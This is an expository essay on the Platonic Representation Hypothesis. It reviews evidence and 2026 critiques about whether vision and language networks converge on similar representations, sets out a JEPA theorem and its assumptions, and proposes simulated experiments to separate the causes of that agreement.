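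A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. Representations from different networks are not directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They used Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest representations in a vision network, then the ten other captions closest to its caption in a language model. The score is the average share of those ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten captions.

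Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision networks, but the highest score was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that could solve more tasks also had representations more similar to one another.

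"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect neural networks' representations to converge. Training a network on more tasks leaves fewer representations that are good enough for all of them. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks' bias towards simple functions favours the simplest of the representations that fit.

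These arguments suggest that the range of suitable representations narrows, but not that only one remains. If a representation is good enough for a set of tasks, so is any recoding of it that later layers can undo, and recoding can change which inputs are close together. A simplicity bias might rule out most recodings, but only if the networks share a standard of simplicity.

### Coarse and fine agreement

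Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even without convergence. Their representations have more dimensions, and researchers usually report the best match among many pairs of layers, so high scores are more likely to arise by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. After the correction, overall similarity showed no clear increase with network size, but agreement about which inputs were neighbours still increased. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the networks did not increasingly agree on how far apart those neighbours were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the way the correction treats the best-matching layers can itself remove the increase in overall similarity. They therefore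 regard overall convergence as an open question.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raise a more serious problem for the agreement about neighbours. Among about a thousand pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles. Among millions, a vision network can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the agreement score between one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the harder test does not fully explain the fall.

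The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours. Vision and language networks therefore seem to form similar broad categories but arrange things differently within them. Longer captions raised the score only up to about 100 to 250 words. The team also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, though better at reasoning, no longer aligned more closely with vision networks.

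Part of the dispute is about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify this. Almost any two representations match if any linear transformation is allowed and there are few test inputs, but almost none match if all distances must be equal.

### A theorem and its assumptions

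In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, turned a version of the hypothesis into a theorem. It concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. Researchers train a JEPA on pairs of inputs that they have declared to be views of related things. The network learns to give the members of each pair similar representations, while keeping its representations as a whole spread out. The theorem makes four assumptions:

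- The world has a finite number of states, and each photograph or text identifies its state exactly.
- The training pairs link the same states, with the same probabilities, in every kind of data.
- Training finds the best possible solution, as if the data were unlimited.
- This solution is unique, apart from rotations.

Let *g*ₘ be the process that turns a state *z* into data of kind *m*, such as photographs, and let *f*ₘ be the network trained on them. Then

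*f*ₘ(*g*ₘ(*z*)) = *Q*ₘ*h*(*z*),

where *h* is the same for every kind of data and *Q*ₘ is a rotation. The proof is short. If one labels every input by its state, all the networks are solving the same problem, so they must reach the same solution.

Balestriero and LeCun also give a bound for one type of JEPA when the pairs differ between two kinds of data. After the best rotation, the typical distance between the two representations is at most

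2√2 · √*k* · ‖*K*₁ − *K*₂‖ / δ.

Here *k* is the length of the representation, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ record how strongly the pairs link any two states. The number δ measures how clearly the *k* strongest patterns in these links stand out from the next strongest.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption about pairs, because the pairs determine which states the networks treat as alike. Goodman and Watanabe showed that logic alone can't settle which states are alike. The theorem therefore shows that learners with the same standard of similarity will agree, but not that all good learners share one.

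The experiments support this reading, because agreement between networks depended on whether they had learned from similar pairs. Balestriero and LeCun trained one network on videos and another on their captions. The two networks' neighbour score was 0.067 when the pairs were different frames and different captions of the same clip, and 0.039 when they were fragments of a single frame or caption. But DINOv2, a standard vision network trained on fragments of single pictures, agreed more with the video network trained on fragments (0.144) than with the one trained on different frames (0.132).

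On Huh and colleagues' original test, a text JEPA with 109 million weights scored 0.184 for alignment with the vision model DINOv2, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion. The JEPA was trained on pairs of descriptions of the same image, covering 940 million web images. Another program had generated many of these descriptions from the images, so visual information had already shaped the text. This is also the small test that Koepke and colleagues criticise, although the JEPA did well on a more demanding one too. Researchers fitted a single linear map between the JEPA and DINOv2 and could then match 46% of photographs to the right caption out of 1,000.

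Networks may also agree because of how people train them. The proof in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin, 2025) covers a simplified kind of network with no nonlinear functions. IAIFI, an institute for physics and AI, attributes the agreement between these networks to a tendency in training that resembles the way physical systems drift towards equilibrium.

### Comparisons with people and animals

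Huh and colleagues review evidence that networks also resemble brains. Networks that recognise objects well tend to respond to pictures in ways that predict activity in the visual system, and some networks that were not trained on human judgements still rate the similarity of images much as people do. Language models, even those trained only on text, arrange colours roughly as people perceive them. Huh and colleagues obtained a similar arrangement from how often colours occur together in photographs.

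The language models' agreement with people is weak evidence that any good learner would arrange colours this way, because people with colour vision wrote the text. The photographs are better evidence, but cameras record colour in a form designed for human eyes.

Children who are born blind and later gain sight can't immediately recognise by sight the shapes they know by touch, but they quickly learn to. This suggests that touch and vision lead to compatible ideas of shape, although both senses belong to the same brain.

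Comparisons between species give mixed results. A review cited by Chan and colleagues reports that flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. However, these neurons form a pinwheel pattern in the visual cortex of only some mammals. Shared ancestry can also explain similarities between animals, including the expectations about objects that human infants share with chicks.

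### Separating the possible causes

Learners can form similar abstractions for many reasons other than a universal bias. Vision and language networks learn from overlapping parts of the internet, and people chose both the pictures and the words. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, and that available hardware favours certain designs. They also expect specialised systems to converge less, because a narrow task may allow shortcuts.

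Limited computing power could have the same effect. A learner that could track every molecule of a gas would not need the concept of temperature. If such limits explain why learners share abstractions, more powerful learners might use finer categories than people do. Huh and colleagues, arguing from capacity, predict the opposite, that larger networks will become more alike.

Even ideal learners need not share a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an ideal learner that prefers programs that are short given the information it already has, so two such learners with different information would have different preferences. Enough shared data would bring their total losses close together, but the theorem that shows this doesn't cover the categories they would use.

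Researchers could separate these causes by training many networks in a simulated orchard where they know the true state of every mango. They would change one factor at a time and measure both how well the networks predict and how easily one network's summaries can be computed from another's in new situations.

| Possible cause of agreement | What to change |
|---|---|
| Shared data | Train the networks on different deliveries from the same orchard |
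| Shared senses | Give one network photographs and the other weights and smells |
| Shared goals | Have one network predict rot and the other predict size |
| Limited computing | Give one network far more units and training time |
| Shared bias | Replace one network with a different kind of learner, or weaken its preference for simple functions |

If agreement falls sharply when one factor changes, that factor was responsible for at least part of the agreement. In the last row, learners with different biases might predict equally well but use different summaries. A shared bias would then explain why similar networks agree, but not every good learner would need that bias. If the learners still use the same summaries, the structure of the orchard is a better explanation. A universal bias would be most plausible if weakening it reduced both agreement and accuracy, in this orchard and in many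 quite different simulated worlds.

Researchers could also change the simulated world, comparing an orchard where the harvest is a natural latent with one like the single-mango example, where several latents predict equally well. If similar networks agreed just as much in the second orchard, their design or training would have to be the reason, because nothing in the data would favour one latent over another. Existing tests mostly use photographs and text that people have made. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly begun to test the hypothesis on networks that predict the effects of actions, the kind that could learn by acting in such an orchard.
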